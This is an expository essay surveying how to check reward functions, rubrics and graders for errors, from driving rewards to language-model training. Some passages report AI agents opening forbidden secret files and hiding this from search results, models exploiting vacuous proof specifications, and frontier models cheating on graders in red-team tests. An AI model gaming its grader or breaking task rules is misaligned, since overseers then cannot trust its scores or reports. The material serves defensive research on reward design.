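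Later experiments gave more hopeful results in ordinary cases. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could often recover the right answer when the output was wrong, even on harder questions than the classifiers were trained on. But these models had learned to give both right and wrong answers in clearly marked contexts, so the results don't guarantee that the same methods would find the honest reporter in a system whose designers can't check the answers.

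## The view that partial checks on a written specification catch most errors

A designer can reject a bad training signal even if she cannot recover her whole objective from people's behaviour. For example, she can know that a self-driving car should stay parked if the alternative is a certain crash, without settling exactly how bad a crash is. If a reward gives the crash a higher return than staying parked, the reward is wrong, whatever the rest of her objective turns out to be. People who favour specification linting rely on the fact that one clear judgment can rule out a signal, even though a handful of judgments cannot show that a signal is right.

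### Eight checks on a written reward

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2022), Knox, Allievi and colleagues proposed eight such checks and applied them to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the papers closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details.

| Check | What the designer looks for | Failures in the survey |
|---|---|---|
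| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of for its results | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Preference orderings | Two trajectories that the reward ranks the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Indifference points | A tolerance for risk that people would reject | All 9 rewards |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained system that the reward encourages | One mild case |
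| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward | All 10 rewards |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | A reward that someone tuned until the agent behaved well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | A missing discount factor, time step or rule for ending an episode | 9 of 10 papers |

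A reward that fails any of the first five checks has a flaw, while failing one of the last three is only a warning. The loophole check needs a trained system, but the designer can do the rest with the written reward and an account of how she arrived at it.

The shaping check follows a rule in the standard textbooks, to reward what the agent should achieve, not how. One of the surveyed rewards penalised changing lanes, which usually encourages steady driving but also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Potential shaping is safe because its terms cancel, but none of the eight closely studied papers with shaped rewards discussed such a guarantee.

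### The crash and the parked car

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared two trajectories. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, is a typical failure. It gives 1 point for each metre travelled, adds a little for gaining speed, and deducts 2 for leaving the lane and 0.00002 for a collision that does total damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway scores about 501, while a car that stays parked scores 0.

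The other two rewards rank the crash below the parked car, so Knox and colleagues tested them with a gamble. They looked for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of these rewards comes from a 2018 paper on turning at intersections. It pays 1 for completing the turn, and deducts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful turn returns 0.8, a crash returns −10.1, and waiting until time runs out returns −1. Therefore

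p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835

An agent trained on this reward scores higher by driving than by waiting if it crashes in fewer than about one turn in six. Each turn is about 20 metres long, so driving breaks even with waiting at one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

Knox and colleagues compared these figures with American accident statistics. All nine rewards scored driving above parking, even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimated a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would.

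The figures are rough. The researchers had to assume route lengths and speeds, and they ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. An intersection is also more dangerous per kilometre than an average road. But these problems are too small to explain a 2,000-fold gap, and they don't make one crash in six turns acceptable.

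Some designers keep the collision penalty low on purpose. An agent that loses thousands of points for every crash early in training may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Either way, the designer has to know the true value, which she can calculate from the gamble. If she would accept one crash in 100,000 turns, the intersection reward needs a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

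The survey is good evidence that simple checks find serious errors in published rewards. It is weaker evidence that they find *most* errors, because nobody had a full list of the errors in these rewards to compare with the checks' findings.

### Bad weights or bad features

A failed check doesn't always mean that the signal class is too narrow. In the CARLA reward, the designers chose the wrong weights. Raising the damage penalty from 0.00002 to more than 501 would rank the parked car above the crash, so the class of rewards that use these terms contains a better one.

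The racing game is different because its reward has no term for collisions. By the same calculation, finishing the track returns 1,065,960, crashing halfway returns 532,980 and staying parked returns 0, all from speed. A positive weight on speed ranks crashing above staying parked, and a negative weight ranks staying parked above finishing. No weight gives the order a driver on a real road would want, which is finishing, then staying parked, then crashing, so the fault is in the choice of features.

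The same reasoning works for any reward that is a weighted sum of features. As in the exact check for policies, the designer can use linear programming to look for weights that satisfy every agreed comparison. But here she needs only the features of the trajectories she compares, not a model of the environment.

Sometimes a reward can satisfy each comparison alone but not all of them together. Suppose a taxi's reward deducts a for each minute late and b for each hard brake. A passenger with a train to catch would rather arrive on time after two hard brakes than ten minutes late after none, so 10a must be greater than 2b. Once she has missed the train, she would rather be twenty minutes late with no hard brakes than ten minutes late with two, so 2b must be greater than 10a. No weights satisfy both. If the reward also includes a deduction for missing the train, then deductions of 0.1 per minute,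 1 per hard brake and 2 for missing the train satisfy both preferences.

A missing attribute is the simplest case of this kind. If two trips have identical features but one is clearly better, no weights on those features can give it a higher score. Knox and colleagues list the attributes they think a driving reward needs, including progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. They admit that judging whether a reward covers each attribute is highly subjective, but they judged that all ten rewards lacked at least one.

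A reward can also include the right attribute in the wrong form. In an earlier version of the article, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) consider a reward for the share of the route completed. One taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, while another cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both complete half the route on average, so this attribute earns them the same reward whatever its weight, although the researchers say they would much prefer the second service. A separate bonus for arriving would distinguish them.

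The same version suggests choosing weights without trial and error by expressing every attribute in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Prices like this help only with attributes the designer remembered to include.

If the judgments are right, a contradiction proves that no weighted sum of the chosen features fits them, though a wider class of functions might. The designer learns much less if she finds no contradiction, especially when she has made few comparisons. With ten features, any ten comparisons will fit some set of weights unless one of them partly repeats the others. The two taxi judgments conflict because they repeat the same trade-off, ten minutes against two hard brakes, from different starting points.

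### A framework that cannot find a contradiction

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure for fitting weights that people without expertise in reinforcement learning can use. The designer first asks why each of her goals matters until she reaches fundamental ones. For example, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". She then picks measurable outcomes for these goals, and an algorithm removes outcomes that others cover. Finally, she answers questions about pairs of imaginary trajectories, and her answers determine the weights.

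The last step treats each possible set of weights as a point in space. Each answer rules out the points on one side of a flat boundary, and the remaining region contains the weights that fit all her answers so far. The algorithm places each new boundary through the middle of that region, so the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

This also means the region never becomes empty, because some weights remain on the side she chose whichever answer she gives. Shi and Knox present the absence of conflicts as an advantage, and it is one if suitable weights exist, as they assume. But the procedure can't reveal when none exist, and they have no step for that case.

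In the taxi example, the first judgment establishes that 10a is greater than 2b. Every remaining set of weights then gives the same answer to the second question, so the procedure would skip it as redundant and miss the passenger's disagreement. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) also drops redundant comparisons, to shorten a test of whether a robot shares a person's values, but it assumes that the robot and the person use the same features. A designer who isn't sure of her features should include some comparisons whose answers the remaining weights already imply.

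### Scoring partial agreement

People make mistakes when they judge trajectories, so a designer may prefer a graded score to a pass-or-fail verdict. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) defines such a score. It takes the number of trajectory pairs that a person and a reward function rank in the same order, subtracts the number they rank in opposite orders, and divides by the total, with an adjustment for ties. The score runs from −1 to 1.

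In the driving example, success returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, whereas a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for a small game in which an agent has to find food and water. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the scores. The setting was favourable, because the "expert" ranking came from the game's own measure of success and so contained no mistakes. The researchers also didn't count the time a real expert would need to produce a ranking.

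The score weights every disagreement equally. With twelve trajectories, a reward that misranks only one of the 66 pairs scores 0.97, even if it ranks a one-in-ten chance of a crash above staying parked. A designer should therefore check which pairs are misranked as well as the total score.

### Distances between reward functions

If the designer already has a reward that she trusts, she can compare another reward with it directly. Numerical differences are a poor guide, since doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. Comparing trained agents can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

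Their distance, called EPIC, takes three steps:

1. Adjust both rewards to remove any potential shaping.
2. Choose a broad range of possible steps in the environment, and find the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards across them.
3. Calculate the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 between rewards that differ only in scale or by potential shaping. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that a constant shift also leaves the distance at 0. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much the designer can lose by optimising the wrong reward, even in a new environment, if the range of steps in the second stage covers the steps the agents take.

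*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that this limit can be too loose to be useful, because it depends on the size of the numbers in the reward, which can be large even when the best and worst policies have nearly the same value. The paper's family of distances also removes redistribution, the shifting of reward between an action's possible outcomes, and so depends on how the environment behaves. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. A small distance guarantees that the worst-case loss is small relative to the gap in value between the best and worst policies, and a large distance means that some choice of policies makes this relative loss large.

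Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The standard version of EPIC correlated at 0.78 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, and a comparable STARC distance at 0.86. Estimates in larger environments are noisy. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two rewards that differed only by shaping was 0.90, but the true distance was 0. The method still ranked the alternatives in the expected order.

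A designer cannot use either distance to check whether she has the right reference. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping learned rewards by similarity, on the theory that a large group is more likely to be right, but this fails if all the rewards are missing the same feature.

STARC distances can still help test expressibility when the reference reward is impractical to use in training. Suppose a hospital can score a scheduling system properly only by following every patient for a year. A designer could build that reward for a small simulation, then find the nearest reward in a class that is easier to compute. If the smallest STARC distance is zero, that class can express the same ranking of policies. If it is well above zero, she needs better features.

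### Requirements that no system can meet

Engineers who build control systems have their own automatic checks for written requirements. In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied when a requirement in temporal logic is *realizable*, which in requirements engineering means that some system can meet it however the environment behaves. Papers on reward design often use the word differently, to mean that a reward can express the requirement.

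Suppose a delivery vehicle has three requirements:

- When the road is clear, drive at 10 metres per second.
- Never slow down by more than 3 metres per second in any one second.
- When the alarm sounds, stop within one second.

The vehicle can meet all three requirements if the alarm never sounds, so they are *consistent*, meaning that at least one possible run satisfies them. But they aren't realizable, because the alarm may sound when the vehicle is at full speed. Removing any one of them makes the other two realizable, so the three form an *unrealizable core*, a minimal set of requirements that no system can meet together. In a document with two hundred requirements, an engineer can use the core to find the three to reconsider.

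She might then add an assumption that the alarm never sounds. This makes the requirements realizable, but the third is *vacuous* because the vehicle satisfies it without doing anything. A vacuity check looks for such requirements, which often indicate a mistake in an assumption or a condition.

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) makes these methods easier to use. Engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English, with separate fields for the condition, component, timing and response. FRET translates the requirements into temporal logic, tests whether they are realizable and identifies sets that conflict. Spectra, a specification language by Shahar Maoz and Jan Oliver Ringert, comes with tools that find unrealizable cores and vacuous requirements.

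Pnueli and Rosner showed that checking full linear temporal logic can take time doubly exponential in the length of the requirement. Spectra avoids this by accepting only a restricted part of the logic, for which the time is polynomial in the number of states. That number can still be large, since thirty yes-or-no variables give about a billion states.

Neither realizability nor expressibility implies the other. "Take action 2 in exactly one state" is realizable, since policy 1-2 does it, but no Markov reward expresses it. The vehicle's requirements are unrealizable, but a grader that reads the whole run can express them by giving 1 when all three hold and 0 otherwise. A system trained on that grader would still violate one of the requirements whenever the alarm sounded at full speed. Both properties are worth checking, because changing the signal won't help if the requirements are unrealizable.

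### Language models as reviewers

Companies that train language models often write their intentions in ordinary prose, which is hard to translate into logic without losing the difference between "must", "should" and "may". In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for conflicts directly in the prose. They tested the method on OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

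They divided the document into 405 rules. Checking every pair would have required more than 80,000 comparisons, so they grouped related rules into 32 sets. They compared only rules with the same level of authority, because the document specifies which rule takes precedence when the levels differ. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation where both rules applied and explain why no response could satisfy both.

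In one conflict between rules, a user asks a model to add comments to some code and reply with only the code, but the code contains a syntax error. One rule forbids changing anything the user didn't ask to change, and another requires code to run. The model must break one of them whether or not it fixes the error.

The method reported 13 possible conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five of them (38.5% precision). Compared with five other methods, it found the most confirmed conflicts, had the highest precision and cost the least per confirmed conflict, at $11.12. The Model Spec's developers responded positively and began discussing the five conflicts.

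Thirteen reports are few enough for a person to read, so a precision of 38.5% is useful. But nobody knows how many conflicts the document contains, or what share of them the method found. Xie and colleagues also count only conflicts between two rules, so the delivery vehicle's requirements would pass, because any two of them are compatible.

In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) measured the share of errors that ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic found in two sets of engineering requirements, one of them from a NASA robotics challenge. They compared the models' reviews with experts' reviews over a hundred runs. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the problems the experts had identified, and wrongly flagged 11% of the items that had none. If one item in five has a problem, about half of that model's warnings would be false alarms. Newer models weren't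 consistently better than older ones.

The models found 47% of problems, which is less than half. They are still worth using because they take almost no effort, particularly since Shefa and colleagues cite estimates that an error can cost over 1,500 times as much to fix once a system is in use. However, they almost always missed unnecessary requirements and incorrect ones. A clear, consistent requirement for the wrong thing matters most to a designer whose signal may not match her intentions, and finding it takes someone who knows what she wanted.

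## Checks on the graders used to train language models

A language model in training often works on a whole task, such as repairing a program or updating a server, before a grader scores the result. The grader can be any program, so its main limit is the evidence it receives. It must give the same score to any two runs that leave identical evidence, even if the designer considers only one of them acceptable.

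### Runs that end in the same state

Many graders for agents read only the final state, such as the files on a disk or the records in a database. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a task where this isn't enough. A company has leaked an API key, a password that one program uses to identify itself to another. The agent must create a new key, switch every service that uses the old one, and then revoke the old one. It must not open two locations that hold other services' secrets. But reading a file doesn't change it, so a run that breaks this rule can end in the same state as one that follows it.

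Ghosh solves this by collecting more evidence. The agent can act only through channels that record its commands, its network requests and any access to the forbidden files. A separate process, which the agent can't reach, signs each record so that later tampering can be detected. After the run, a program with no network access calculates the reward from these records and the final state. The reward is 1 only if the agent meets all seven of the task's requirements. One of these, like the ban on accessing the forbidden files, concerns what the agent does during the run: it must not revoke a key while a running service still uses it.

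Three Claude models attempted the task eight times each, and they opened a forbidden file in 11 of the 24 runs. Haiku did so seven times, Sonnet three times and Opus once. The agents opened the file when they searched every file in the project for leftover copies of the old key. Some removed the forbidden file from the search results, apparently taking "don't open" to mean "don't show". In ten of the 11 runs the agent met every other requirement, so a grader that checked only the final state would have given it full marks.

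Ghosh then added a paragraph that restated the rule at the point where agents were breaking it and explained that filtering the results didn't make the search acceptable. None of the 24 runs with this paragraph broke the rule. The experiment can't show whether the paragraph's position or its wording made the difference.

These models were only being tested, and training on a final-state grader could make the problem worse, because breaking a rule is often the easiest way to succeed. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents with an extra penalty for each forbidden action that a simple program could detect. On a benchmark of real computer commands, a small model trained only on outcomes took an average of 3.71 harmful actions per run, compared with 0.66 when trained with the penalty. Its success rate was only about 10% either way, so the result is weak evidence about whether the penalty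 would hinder a more capable agent. The penalty also has to be combined with a reward for success. When the researchers used it alone, success fell to zero every time, because an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

Li and Shi wrote their rules by hand, and a designer can't penalise something she hasn't thought of. Tools that write graders automatically may even steer her away from rules like theirs. *Veritas* (2026) instructs a language model to write graders that judge "observable task completion" rather than implementation details, because a task often has several correct solutions. This suits programming exercises where any working code will do, but it tends to exclude requirements on how the agent did the work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead gives each run two scores, one for how well the agent carried out each part of the task and one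 for whether a user would consider the task done.

### Adding up a rubric

A rubric lists criteria for a good response and gives each one a number of points. A judge, usually another language model, decides which criteria the response meets. The reward is normally the share of the available points that it earns:

R = (w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here wₖ is the number of points for criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. For a criterion that names a fault, gₖ is 1 if the response avoids the fault.

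Very different responses can earn the same total score on a rubric. Suppose a medical rubric gives 4 points for the correct dose and 1 point for each of four background facts. A response with the correct dose and no background then ties with one that has all the background and the wrong dose. This is only a bad choice of weights, which the designer can fix by making the dose worth 5 points.

Sometimes no weighting of a rubric's criteria can express the objective. Suppose a patient needs one of two drugs but must not take both, and the rubric has one criterion for recommending each drug. As in the two-state task, the two acceptable answers (either drug alone) always have the same combined score as the two unacceptable ones (both drugs or neither). No weights can therefore score both acceptable answers above both unacceptable ones, so the designer needs a new criterion. If each drug is worth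 1 point and "does not recommend both" is worth 2, either drug alone earns 3 points, while both or neither earns 2.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the ordinary sum over rubric criteria with a method from educational testing. They treat each criterion as an exam question, with a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. The reward is the level of quality that best explains which criteria the response met. In one comparison, this reward separated 83.3% of pairs of medical responses that met the same number of criteria. One model trained with it met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than when trained with the ordinary sum, but two other models gained almost nothing.

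This method wouldn't help with the two drugs. Meeting another criterion always raises the estimated quality, so recommending both would still score higher than recommending one. Yazdani and colleagues assume that all the criteria measure a single underlying quality, and suggest that rubrics with trade-offs may need several.

Another option is to make some criteria compulsory. *Anchor* (2026) scores business plans out of 100, with 25 points for meeting the constraints. The other 75 points, mostly for the plan's quality, are available only if the plan breaks no constraint. Unless one of a few faults sets its whole score to zero, a plan that meets the constraints therefore outranks every plan that doesn't.

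But training maximises the average score, so the trade-off returns. Suppose one policy always produces a valid plan worth 40. Another produces a plan worth 100 nine times out of ten, and otherwise produces one that breaks a tenth of the constraints and earns 22.5. The second policy averages 92.25, so training favours it. The compulsory criteria rank individual plans as the designer wants, but they don't express the requirement that a policy never risk an invalid plan.

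### What a rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse responses if the rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the judge's mistakes from the rubric's. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge or a strong one. A panel of three frontier models then marked the same responses with the same rubrics.

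To measure the judge's mistakes, the researchers calculated the share of the credit it gave for criteria it had newly begun to mark as met that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects.

To test the rubric, the panel compared medical responses from the original model with responses from the model trained with the strong judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The same panel reached opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, so a better judge can't fix this problem.

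Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were weighted too heavily toward what a response should include. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or check that something is absent carried only 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every false or irrelevant statement it might contain. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of verification and absence criteria that it met fell slightly.

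This evidence is correlational, and the researchers haven't tested whether different weights would solve the problem. The language models on the panel may also share a bias toward shorter answers. But a designer can count the two kinds of criteria in her own rubric before training. She can also add a false claim or an irrelevant paragraph to a good response and have the judge mark it again. If applying the rubric correctly would leave every mark unchanged, the rubric needs another criterion.

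In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) use similar edits to test a rubric's existing criteria. The rubric's author changes a response so that the correct mark for one criterion flips, then checks that the judge's mark flips too. One criterion prohibited alliteration in a poem, and the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration until the author defined the term more carefully.

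Training a small model on 1,000 prompts with expert-written criteria raised the share of criteria it met on new prompts by 15.5 percentage points. It also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside benchmarks. These results are a good argument for rubrics, but the outside benchmarks also use rubrics, so the gains don't show whether the model improved or declined in ways that rubrics tend to miss.

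### Specifications that prove too little

A proof checker can establish that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input, which no test suite can do, but not that the specification matches what the designer meant. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, cites an audit that reported 4,833 problems in five benchmarks for formal proof. Some of the formal statements were vacuous, and others were impossible to prove.

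In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) ran into this problem while training a model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The model earned its full reward when the checker proved that its program satisfied the task's specification. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Some specifications required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned zero passed. Others contained a helper function that already calculated the answer, and the model's program called it. Tan found these failures in a handful of examples, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement they explain.

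Tan then had a language model rate each task in a larger collection on how difficult it was, how faithful its specification was to its description, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. Of the 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed. The best reward on held-out tasks was 0.25 with this filtered set, compared with 0.58 before. The range of tasks and the format of the answers had also changed, so the filter may not account for the whole difference.

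Vacuous specifications are an even bigger problem when the model writes the specification itself. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write specifications for existing programs. A specification that permits any output always passes the proof checker. A less obvious failure is a specification that only requires a program for finding the largest number in a list to return a number "at least as large as every number in the list". The program meets this requirement, but so would an answer of 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

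Huang and colleagues run each program on sample inputs, replace its outputs with wrong ones, and reward specifications that reject them. A specification earns 0.2 if the code compiles, another 0.3 if the checker verifies it, and up to 0.5 for the share of wrong outputs it rejects. Under this formula alone, a trivially true specification would earn 0.5, more than the 0.2 for a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification, so a filter gives trivially true specifications a reward of zero. In the largest model they trained, the share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 18.2% to 24.3%, and the share of specifications that the checker verified nearly doubled to 10.4%.

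A designer could use the same kind of test on specifications like Tan's before training. It would catch the specification that accepts any non-negative answer, but not the ones that give the solution away, because a specification that calculates the right answer rejects every wrong one. The designer wanted the model to work out the algorithm for itself, but a grader that checks only outputs can't express this requirement, because a program that implements the algorithm itself can have the same outputs as one that calls the helper.

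The test also takes the existing program as its standard, so if the program has a bug, the most accurate specification describes the bug. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of completeness can't recover an intention that isn't in the code.

### Random and systematic errors

A training signal can still express the objective when the grader makes some kinds of mistakes. Suppose a grader accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, and the errors are otherwise random. Wrong answers then earn a on average and right answers earn 1 − b, so right answers still earn more as long as a + b is less than 1. If both error rates are 20%, the averages are 0.2 and 0.8, a gap of 0.6 instead of the 1 a perfect grader would give.

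A systematic error can change how a grader ranks answers. If the grader accepts every wrong answer that has a particular feature, those answers score at least as well as right ones, and training can teach the model to produce them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether errors are systematic matters more than the overall error rate. In one study they review, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions reduced a model's final math score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a single systematic error that the model could exploit reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

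Graders err in different directions depending on what they check. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference rarely accept wrong answers, but they reject roughly 7% to 14% of right ones, often because of formatting. Unit tests more often accept incorrect programs than reject correct ones. Language models used as judges also tend to accept wrong answers, and one accepted 33.6% of them on a mathematics benchmark. Even an answer checker that makes no mistakes can express the wrong goal. For example, right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward a model for admitting ignorance, even when the designer wants it to.

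A designer can measure these rates before training, but they may change as training proceeds. The share of wrong answers that one judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers became stronger. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring errors on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. Their evidence comes from a narrow range of systems, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

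### Attacking the grader before training

A designer can look for systematic errors in a grader by having a language model try to earn the reward without doing the task. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks this way. Three frontier models found ways to cheat on 409 of them, or 22%.

The researchers then automated the repairs. They moved each grader to an isolated environment that the agent couldn't modify, and had one copy of a language model attack the grader while another fixed the weaknesses it found. The attacker could read the grader's code. Each repair had to pass a review, the repaired grader had to accept solutions already known to be legitimate, and a fresh agent had to be able to complete the task honestly. On one benchmark, the stronger model, Claude Opus 5, passed 93.1%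 of its honest attempts before the repairs and 91.2% afterwards. With repairs made without these checks, it passed only 71.2%.

The models that made the repairs were weaker than the ones that tested them. Before the repairs, Opus 5 could cheat on 295 of 310 tasks. Afterwards, it failed in all three of its attempts on 201 of those 295. Three attempts are few, since a method that works one time in five would fail all three about half the time. The repairs were much less effective when Opus 5 could read the grader's code, with its rate of successful cheating per attempt on the same benchmark falling only from 99.3% to 63.1%. Zeng and colleagues haven't yet tested the repaired graders in training, where a model would have far more than three attempts.

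Ghosh uses a simpler test. Before anyone uses a grader, it must give full marks to every honest solution and zero to every scripted cheat. The released tasks come with four honest solutions and 40 cheats, and a new cheat is added for each newly discovered weakness. A pass proves that the grader handles those 44 runs correctly. Ghosh also reports 127 runs on eight tasks in which Opus 5.5 never took a shortcut that the grader rewarded, but says that this is not a proof and that a model trained against the graders might still find such a shortcut.

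When one of these tests fails, the designer can look for the cause by comparing the evidence left by the cheating run with the evidence left by an honest one. If the evidence differs, a better grader could tell the runs apart, so the fault is in the implementation. If it is the same, no change to the grader's code will help, and she has to collect more evidence. Isolating the grader can make this second problem more common, because the grader then receives only the files the agent is supposed to produce. The automated repairs can change which files it receives, but the finished files may still not show how the agent made them.

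Zeng and colleagues' method also takes the task's instructions as given. If the instructions for replacing the leaked key had not mentioned the other services' secrets, a run that opened those secrets would count as an honest solution, and the review would check that the grader accepted it.

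## The view that a close proxy is enough and training will show the gap

Most training signals in use are proxies, and many systems trained on them work well. Empiricists conclude that a designer seldom needs a signal that expresses her objective exactly. They recommend picking a plausible proxy, training briefly, scoring the result with an independent measure and fixing what goes wrong. This method doesn't require a model of the environment or a list of acceptable policies. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, add that an exact match is impossible in many domains, such as driving, where much of what matters is hard to measure.

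This case assumes that a close proxy does little harm, and that training reveals a harmful one in time.

### Any two different rewards disagree somewhere

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In its main example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, and the robot always either cleans a room or leaves it, this proxy never reverses the true ranking of two policies, though it ties some whose true rewards differ. If she rewards only the attic, the two rewards are hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth more.

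When the robot can act at random, even the smaller omission reverses the ranking of two policies. Cleaning the attic half the time is worth 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every time is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

The paper proves that in any finite environment, if two Markov rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, even when random policies are included, then either they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The visitation vectors of random policies fill a solid region, and each reward increases in one direction through it. Unless the two directions are the same, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. The argument works for any solid region, however small, so it also covers the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones.

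For a finite set of policies, which has no such region, the paper finds that every reward has an inexact proxy without reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visitation vectors must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so two rewards either rank the policies identically, rank them in opposite orders, or include at least one reward that ties all the policies.

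The theorem compares two Markov rewards, so it doesn't directly cover an objective that no reward expresses. Such an objective can still have a proxy that never reverses its ranking of policies. For example, if the objective is "always stay safe" and an agent in a single state takes an unsafe action with the same probability at every step, a penalty for each unsafe action only adds distinctions between unsafe policies.

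Training also may not find a reversal that exists. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* says that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and that its definition of hackability is arguably too strict. If a dishwashing robot's reward ignores the possibility that the robot might solve climate change, the omission makes no difference in practice. The theorem therefore refutes the idea that an inexact Markov proxy can be safe however much it is optimised, but it doesn't show how much harm a given proxy will do.

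### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when the harm from optimising an incomplete proxy is large. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its minimum.

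Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 5, 5 and 7 and can't fall below zero. One path the system could take is:

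| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A designer who checked utility partway would see an improvement and might conclude that the proxy worked.

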